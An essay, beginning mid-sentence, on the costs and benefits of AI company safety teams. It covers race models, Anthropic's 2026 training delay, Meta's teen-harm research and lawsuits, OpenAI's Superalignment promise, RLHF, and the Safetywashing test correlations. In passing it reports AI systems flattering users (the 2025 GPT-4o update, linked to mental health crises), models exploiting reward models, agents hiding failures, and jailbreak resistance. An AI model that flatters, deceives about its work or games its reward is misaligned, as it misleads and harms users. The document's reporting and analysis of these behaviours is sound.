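
where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three labs, Gan uses r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, which gives about 8.3%. Under a common rule that slows every lab equally, nobody falls behind and each lab's research counts for all the danger it creates. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the danger by only 0.25%.

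Most of this difference comes from labs competing for the prize. In Gan's main example, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario and then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, so these figures are not forecasts.

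Larger safety budgets help less than one might expect in this model. If every lab has to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the labs also speed up their capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. However, Gan leaves out customer revenue, so the labs lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers. This omission probably exaggerates the speed-up.

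### When restraint lasts

A company that slows down loses less if its rivals slow down too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

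In this model, a firm that can convince its rivals it will go slowly should cause them to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A safety team with real power to stop a release might help make that promise believable. Gan is less optimistic, because whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize. In the three-lab example, a little restraint by one lab doesn't change the others' pace, and a lot of restraint slows them only partly.

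Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when restraint can last without a government to enforce it. Two firms choose how fast to improve their AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the better AI gets ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Let λ measure this risk, let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let α and β measure how much a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. There are three cases:

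- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep to a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last but constant racing cannot, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain by slowing for a while.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would do better if both went slowly. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it also races. Slowing down alone lowers its earnings by only about 1.5%, which is enough to keep it racing.

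Faster safety research can change this. If g rises to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and constant racing is no longer stable at a risk of 0.9. A firm gains less by outpacing safety research when that research moves almost as fast as the firm can. A productive safety team could therefore reduce what its company loses by holding back. However, both firms in the model get the same safety progress for free, so neither has to decide whether to pay for it, as real companies must.

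In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its best model can build a lead before the other firm responds. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level only once, so they mainly use the information to judge how much caution they must give up to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other, so a firm that can see its rival speed up can also deter it from doing so.

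### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outran safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said such one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Thezvi took the company's October filing to mean it would not slow down alone.

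On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Smaller-scale research continued.

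Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company's leaders made the decision, so the delay can be attributed to the safety teams only as far as their findings or advice persuaded those leaders. Under a chief executive who did not want to slow down, the same findings might not have caused any delay.

In Gan's model, a lab that is level with two rivals has a 33.3% chance of winning. Finishing six weeks later lowers that to about 31.1%. If the prize is worth $500 billion, the lab's expected loss is about $11 billion, far more than any plausible payroll for a safety team. But delaying one training run by six weeks need not delay all later work by as much, because staff can use the time to prepare a better run and the chips can be used for other work. If the lab finishes only three days late, the expected loss is about $800 million.

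The benefit to everyone else may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This fits Gan's result that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule shared by all labs. The estimate does not include the value of what Anthropic learns during the six weeks, which could matter more than the postponement.

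### Sales lost to restrictions

A company also loses money when it refuses customers or blocks what they want to do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists decisions that Amodei cited in reply to a critic, including very strict biology filters, a delay to a model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi agrees that these decisions were expensive for Anthropic but gives no figures.

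Any sales lost because of the biology filters should probably count as a cost of the safety team. The retrained classifier still blocked drug developers' requests, which gave those customers a reason to go to a competitor. The loss of Chinese companies as customers shouldn't be counted, because a company without a safety team can also decide not to sell in a country for political or national security reasons, and closing the team would not bring those customers back.

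### Whether AI researchers make the team cheaper

AI systems can now do some alignment research at very low cost, as in Anthropic's teacher-and-student experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents at Anthropic ten measurable problems in small open models, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A company may soon need far fewer people to look for solutions to problems like these, which a test can score.

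Safety research still needs people to decide which problems to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Newer models have shown no obvious progress. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three of them in November, two scored close to chance and one scored below it. A company that replaced its senior safety researchers with these models could run many more experiments, but it would choose them badly.

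When AI does the research, some of the spending also moves from pay to computing. In the July sample week, safety took about 12% of the computing power that Anthropic used for research carried out by AI, twice its share of research computing overall. Cheaper research doesn't shorten a delay that the company's leaders have chosen. AI may even increase what the company loses by waiting, because it also speeds up work on the next model, so the company gives up more progress in each week of delay. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% in March.

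## What a company risks by knowing about harms and employing people who speak up

Employing a safety team exposes a company to risks that don't appear in its budget. Lawyers can use the team's research against the company, and team members can resign publicly or leave to start a competitor.

### Meta's research on teenagers

The best-documented case of research harming the company that paid for it is that of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. More than a decade ago, Meta hired social scientists to study how its services affected people. According to Vanian (2026), in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, it did this partly to show that it took the risks seriously.

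In fall 2018, Meta employees proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use. They considered inviting Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist, but some worried that he would suggest changes the product teams would refuse to make. Meta never carried out the audit, according to Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* (2026). A spokesperson said that other research had led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers.

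In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Lawyers for US school districts say Meta then called off further work, according to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025). One employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed.

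On September 14, 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published a story based on internal Meta documents that an employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. In one study, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The next day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to his top executives that the company might need to change how it studied social issues. He said that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them." He thought YouTube was deliberately avoiding the subject, and that Twitter and Snap might lack the resources to study it. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a report by The Verge, describes the email and the replies.

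Two executives wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan thought it was the responsible thing to do, but suggested limiting it to problems clearly linked to Meta's products. David Ginsberg largely agreed and added that the research helped Meta make a good product, regardless of its effect on society. Guy Rosen then set out a range of options. The mildest was to bring together the teams that studied sensitive topics and control access to their work more tightly. The most extreme was to disband the teams and hire outsiders when necessary.

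The executives chose to centralize the teams and planned to announce this shortly after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the news would leak and make it look as though he had been hiding something, so Meta announced it before he testified.

### The 2026 trials

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023, and a jury heard the case from February 2 to March 24, 2026, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Jurors watched a recorded deposition in which lawyers asked Zuckerberg about his own staff's research. One researcher had written that Facebook's average effect on people's well-being was slightly negative. According to a staff chart, about 20% of 11-year-olds used Instagram every month, although the minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg replied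 that he understood the general consensus on well-being to be different, and that he didn't know how staff had produced the chart, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*. Mosseri told the jury that some of the leaked work was "problematic research."

The jurors found that Meta had misrepresented how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. They counted thousands of violations, each with its own penalty, and the penalties totaled $375 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In August, after a second phase without a jury, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change how its platforms work for children. Meta said it would appeal.

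The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, including $4.2 million from Meta. Meta had blamed her problems on a difficult home life. Her lawyer answered with the findings of Meta's Project MYST study, according to Overturned's *Meta to Make Platform Changes and Pay Nearly $1 Billion*.

The largest sum came from a federal case in Oakland. The states argued that Meta's research had linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and worries about body image while the company played down those risks in public, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to decide the deception claims in Meta's favor before trial because important facts were still in dispute. On August 26, in the trial's second week,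 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to nearly every US state and territory, though it continues to deny wrongdoing. About 30% of the money depends on other platforms adopting similar protections and paying a matching sum; otherwise Meta pays at most about $12.7 billion, according to Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026).

*Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Bradley Olson, 2026) uses a larger total and points out that AI companies lack the legal protections that shielded websites for decades. But $25 billion of Meta's recent penalties comes from another New Mexico case, over what the company told Facebook users about privacy (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026). That penalty shouldn't count as a cost of studying teenagers.

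### How much of the bill came from the research

Meta would probably have faced many of these lawsuits even without its researchers. Parents and schools could see teenagers' problems, and outside academics were studying those problems. Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, reports that lawyers in New Mexico also confronted Zuckerberg with emails from users complaining of addictive or "problematic" use, some sent as early as 2008. Meta would have received those emails even if it had never hired a social scientist.

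Even if only a fifth of the $12.7 billion resulted from Meta's own research, the research cost the company about $2.5 billion, enough to pay 300 researchers $1 million a year for more than eight years. But Meta can afford it. Its profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, and its shares fell by only about half a percent after the August judgment in New Mexico and then regained most of the loss, according to KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). A young AI company that loses money every quarter would find a similar bill much harder to pay.

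AI safety teams produce the same kind of evidence as part of their job. OpenAI's tests of Astra, for example, left a record that the company knew about the danger. If OpenAI had released the model without extra protection and criminals had then used it for a major attack, the victims' lawyers would have wanted that record. According to Tech Defused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*, experts have warned since the verdicts that OpenAI and Anthropic face trade-offs like Meta's.

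### Why it is also risky not to know

The companies that Zuckerberg thought had avoided the problem were also taken to court. The Los Angeles jury found YouTube negligent as well as Meta. In October Meta settled with both plaintiffs before the next trial there, and TikTok and YouTube had already settled, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). These companies have paid far less than Meta, but they are also smaller in social media or did different things, so we can't infer from the gap how much Meta's research cost it. Apple is an even worse comparison because, as 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* points out, it doesn't run a social network.

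A company that already suspects a problem also finds it hard to stay ignorant without leaving evidence of that choice. The proposal for the 2018 audit and Zuckerberg's email about doing less research both came out in a lawsuit. Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* that documents released in October 2026 suggest Meta rebuffed other internal efforts to study teenagers' health. A jury may think worse of a company that decided not to look than of one that looked and found nothing. In some cases, courts can also hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about.

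Meta's settlement with the states requires it to accept scrutiny it doesn't control. An independent auditor will check whether its new safety features work, and a new independent foundation will study teenagers' well-being, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

Whether a company gains financially from knowing about a harm depends mostly on what it does with the knowledge. Suppose a chatbot has a flaw that gives its maker a 10% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, an expected loss of $100 million. If the safety team finds the flaw and the company spends $20 million on a fix that reduces the chance of losing to 2%, its total expected cost is $40 million, which is $60 million less than if nobody had looked. If the company ignores the finding, and the team's memo would double the damages in a loss, its expected loss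 rises to $200 million.

If the fix costs $150 million instead, a company that knows about the flaw should make the fix, because the total of $170 million is less than the $200 million it would expect to lose by doing nothing. But it would have lost only $100 million on average if it had never looked, so in this case the company is better off not knowing, although its users are worse off.

Research is most dangerous to a company when it is likely to reveal problems that are expensive to fix. Meta had many of these because it earns money from people's attention, and endless scrolling and autoplay keep them on its platforms. One of its researchers, discussing about a million people who spent more than 30 hours a week on Instagram, said it was a judgment call whether the group was large enough to justify a response. Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* interprets the August ruling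 as requiring a company to do more than the minimum about problems like this. An AI company is in a similar position when the only good fix for a dangerous ability is to delay its best model.

Companies can try to reduce the risk by keeping research secret. A senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research because outsiders would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. But Meta's research got out anyway, first when Haugen leaked the documents and again when courts made the company hand over more. Secrecy also left Meta open to the accusation that it had concealed what it knew, which is hard to make against a company that publishes its alarming results, as OpenAI did with Astra. But publishing can also bring criticism. Zuckerberg complained in his email that journalists used Meta's research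 to attack it rather than giving it credit for looking.

### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

Employees can also damage a company by publicly saying that it broke a promise. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher, led the company's Superalignment team from its start in July 2023. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

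OpenAI's promise to the team was vague. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. One said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. In December 2023 the team still published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the problem that Anthropic later gave to copies of Claude, but one source said the shortage of chips had held back more ambitious ideas.

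In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and delivered the news. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after that, because it had lost the one member with enough influence to argue for them. Another said the team had had trouble from the start.

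Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team of about 25 people. At least six other safety researchers had left in the months before. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the company's leaders.

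OpenAI had also made departing employees sign agreements not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who broke them could lose shares they had already earned. When the news outlet Vox reported this, Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed," had not known about the provision, and would have it changed. The agreements were supposed to protect OpenAI's reputation, but they became the subject of a second news story about the company that week.

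### Whether the promise was a net loss

Some people argue that even a purely selfish OpenAI would have promised nothing, promised less, or kept its word, because the bad publicity from breaking the promise outweighed the good publicity from making it.

The effect on sales is hard to find. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). If customers left because of Superalignment, other customers more than replaced them. The company also kept the chips it had promised the team, while it was short of chips, and could use them for products. If those products earned enough, OpenAI may have come out ahead financially.

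The damage to hiring and trust is easier to see. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence. Kahn's report also raised doubts about OpenAI's other public commitments, which matters to a company that wants governments to accept voluntary promises instead of stricter rules. Nobody has measured this loss, so the claim that OpenAI lost overall by making the promise is plausible but unproven.

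The claim that OpenAI should have kept its promise is stronger, because keeping it would have taken little of the company's computing power. The promise covered a share of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its supply has grown enormously since. If OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and doubled its supply each year, giving the team 5 units a year would have taken 5% of the supply in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. Even 20 units a year would have fallen to 2.5% of the supply by the fourth year. For comparison, Anthropic put about 6% of its research computing into safety in its July 2026 sample.

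The early years would have been the most expensive, and OpenAI could have asked the team to wait for most of its chips. If the promise allowed that, giving the team a small share in the first year didn't break it. OpenAI later gave a different defense, saying it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company and was still keeping the commitment. Neither reading helped OpenAI much in May 2024, because it had never explained the promise to the people counting on it.

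Promising less would also have been safer, but less useful. The team attracted attention because 20% was so much, and 2% might have attracted very little. OpenAI could have kept the 20% figure and written down how it would calculate the amount, who would receive it and when.

It's less clear that OpenAI's leaders made a bad decision in July 2023, given what they knew. They could hardly have predicted that the team's leader would help fire the chief executive four months later. But they could have noticed that a four-year promise depended on a budget they revised every quarter, and that the team relied on one executive's influence to get its share.

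### Anthropic as a cost to OpenAI

The departures that cost OpenAI the most may have happened before it formed its Superalignment team. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

That comparison favors Anthropic, because Anthropic counts sales through partners such as cloud companies in full and OpenAI does not. Counting those sales in full raised an estimate of OpenAI's annualized revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). If the same adjustment applies to the quarter, OpenAI's revenue was about $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

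If Anthropic didn't exist, only some of its customers would have gone to OpenAI. Others would have gone to Google or bought less AI. But if even a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, the split cost OpenAI $1.7 billion in sales in a single quarter, far more than a safety team's pay for the same period.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI lost those people because it employed safety staff or because it didn't give them what they wanted. Employing people who care a lot about safety probably made the split more likely, since a company that hired only people indifferent to these risks would have had fewer employees ready to leave over them. The people who left also shared views about risk, and they had met and learned to train large models at OpenAI.

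But many of the founders were not safety staff in the narrow sense. Daniela Amodei had been vice president of safety and policy, while Tom Brown was first author of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that made the company's reputation in 2020. Jared Kaplan was first author of the paper showing that language models improve predictably as they get bigger. OpenAI would have wanted Brown and Kaplan even if it had never employed a safety team, and it benefited greatly from their work before they left.

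People also leave AI companies to compete with them for reasons that have little to do with safety. Mira Murati, who as OpenAI's chief technology officer helped decide on the Superalignment team's requests for chips, left in 2024 and founded her own AI company. Investors will pay a great deal for a group that knows how to build large models, so OpenAI would probably have lost some senior people to startups whatever it did about safety.

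Amodei has said he left OpenAI because of disagreements about how to build and sell AI, and that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive. This suggests OpenAI ignored, or at least rejected, what he wanted. OpenAI might have kept him and the colleagues who left with him by giving them more control over the company, but that could have meant slower releases or different leaders. Either would have been a real sacrifice for the people running OpenAI in 2020, who could not know that Anthropic would later outsell them.

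### The cost of having a team and the cost of treating it badly

To separate losses caused by having a safety team from losses caused by how the company treated it, we can ask which ones the company would still have suffered if it had acted on the team's findings and kept its promises. OpenAI could have avoided most of the Superalignment scandal while keeping the team, so most of that loss came from how it treated the team. The same is true of the exit agreements. Meta could have avoided the charge of concealment by being more open about its research, but the findings would still have embarrassed it and given plaintiffs something to quote, so that part of the loss came from doing the research at all. Anthropic's founding is harder to classify, because nobody knows what it would have taken for OpenAI to keep the founders.

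Treating a safety team well also costs money. The company may have to pay for the $150 million fix, give the team scarce chips, or hold back a model while competitors release theirs. Anyone who blames a company's losses on treating its team badly should therefore count these expenses as part of the cost of having the team.

Some of a safety team's demands are much easier to meet than others. Staff who build new models usually mind losing a few percent of their chips less than having a safety review delay a launch. A company can therefore avoid internal conflict by giving its safety team plenty of chips and no power over releases. Critics say this arrangement serves to protect the company from bad publicity, while defenders answer that the team can still do valuable research. OpenAI's Superalignment team mostly needed chips for research, and the company refused even this easier kind of request.

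A company that expects to ignore a safety team's findings has the strongest selfish reason not to employ one. It would pay for the research, leave the problems in place and supply evidence to the people who later sue it.

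## When safety research pays for itself in the product

A safety team can return much more to its company than it costs if its research improves the product, because every customer then pays for the improvement. The argument against safety teams assumes that a team returns less than it costs, but the opposite has happened at least once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research and is now a standard stage in training language models, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes.

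### How training on human feedback works

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, which is different from doing what someone asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog, it produced three more story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the company's Alignment team and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which writes the story. They used three steps:

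1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests, some from OpenAI's customers and some that the contractors made up.
2. For each of about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. The researchers then trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict these rankings.
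3. The language model answered about 31,000 requests. The reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read the answers.

Ranking nine answers gives the reward model 36 pairs to learn from. It assigns each answer a number, r, and the difference between two numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

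The predicted probability is 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained hard against it can learn to exploit them. The third step therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r − β log(π/π₀),

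where π is the probability that the language model now gives to its answer, π₀ is the probability it gave after the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, for example, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses about 0.46 points. This discourages the model from drifting toward strange answers that happen to score well.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, such as summarizing a document, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

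These are contractors' opinions, and OpenAI had written their instructions. But other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. Fortune (2022) reported that customers who tried InstructGPT before its full release also much preferred it.

The extra training took little computing compared with pretraining. The third step for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 had used 3,640, so this step added about 1.6%. These figures leave out salaries, contractors' pay and failed experiments, but Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better way to help their customers than training a bigger model.

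The training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on standard tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, translation and a version of SQuAD. This matters commercially because, as OpenAI says in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), people are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes a model worse at tasks they care about.

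Customers may hardly have noticed the remaining drop in test scores, because the standard tests mostly measure question answering and classification, which made up only about 18% of their use of OpenAI's models. Brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%.

InstructGPT provides less evidence about safety that customers don't ask for. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm, and they left refusing dangerous requests for later work. The finished model usually followed harmful instructions. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

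### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers who build products on its models, the first time it had applied its alignment research to something it sold. When it launched ChatGPT that November, OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods and small changes to the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI started from a newer model in its GPT-3.5 series.

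ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). Microsoft began building the technology into its search engine and office software through a $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

People disagree about how much of this success came from human feedback. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The reader guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and credited most of that to RLHF. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method, disagreed. He thought the most important changes were that ordinary people could talk to ChatGPT directly, that it was easy to try, and that it reached a public that hadn't noticed how good language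 models already were. He thought training on good example conversations, without the rankings, would have had a very similar effect.

The reader later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which the reader thought behaved too badly to be commercially viable. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, which would make it a useful comparison if true. A third person suggested that RLHF does more to prevent terrible answers than to improve ordinary ones. This seems plausible, and it could matter a lot for sales, because a company may decide whether to launch a chatbot based on its worst answers.

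OpenAI could have profited even if Christiano is right. The InstructGPT paper lists 20 authors, who would have cost $20 million a year at $1 million each. In the third quarter of 2026, 1% of OpenAI's revenue was about $100 million, five times as much. But OpenAI can't credit its own researchers with all the money it makes from RLHF today, because rivals use the method for free, and OpenAI could have copied it from them if they had found it first. The early work gave OpenAI a head start, and probably staff who knew how to use the method well.

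### Newer safety work, and the case of flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. Reducing it ought to make a product better, since a user who asks whether a business plan is sound needs an honest answer, although users often like flattery, at least at first.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

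In a trial before the release, users seemed to like the new model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. The company sided with the users and released it. OpenAI already had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made them part of its launch tests, so the safety research it was paying for had no effect on the decision.

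According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the flattering version won the trial because people came back to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. That October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", partly because the newer, more restrained GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users. The company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

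So less flattery can mean less use. The evidence is imperfect because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and people who miss an old chatbot may get used to the new one. But it suggests that the head of a chatbot business who cares mostly about return visits would fund little work against sycophancy.

Some companies even trained their models to flatter users on purpose. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said ChatGPT's makers used RLHF to make it flattering because users reacted badly to honest descriptions of their personalities. Safety researchers invented RLHF to teach models what people want, and it works even when what people want is bad for them.

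Some customers want less flattery. An experienced manager who wants plain facts might trust a blunter assistant more, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. A company that sells mainly to businesses may therefore earn more from reducing sycophancy than one that depends on people chatting for leisure. A researcher at the initiative said that developers reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the changes help.

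The link to sales is more obvious for work that makes AI agents more reliable. A business that gives an agent a day of programming work loses that day if the agent fails, and loses more if the agent hides the failure. Such a customer should be willing to pay for an agent that deceives less. But a better score on a deception test doesn't necessarily mean a better product. For example, Anthropic measured Claude's improvements to Opus 4.8 with alignment tests, which don't show whether the improvements would increase sales.

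Interpretability could pay indirectly by helping engineers find the causes of faults that customers complain about. A company could test this by comparing how long its engineers take to fix such faults with and without interpretability tools.

### Whether the company would do this work anyway

If safety research improves the product, product staff have a reason to do it themselves. A company without a safety team would still notice that customers want a chatbot that follows instructions. The safety team might then be left with the research that doesn't make the company money. In that case RLHF would be a much better argument for funding product research than for employing a safety team.

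Christiano believes that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. A reader who disagreed pointed out that when ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic was the only other company that had set up its own RLHF training, and many of the same people worked there. If the commercial value had been obvious, more companies would probably have tried.

Some safety problems may also go away as models improve, without any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how closely safety tests track general ability. The researchers gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score per model. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model was always the safer one, and −100% means it was always the less safe one. They treated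 anything below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers in conversation that people like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people of different groups alike | 33.2% |
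| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the tests mostly measured general ability. A company can improve its scores on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They advise safety researchers to skip problems that will go away as models get bigger and work on those that will persist or get worse.

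A company that follows this advice may end up with safety work that customers are less willing to pay for. Bigger models already bring the improvements in the top half of the table, so a safety team adds most in the bottom half, with improvements such as limiting what a chatbot knows about anthrax.

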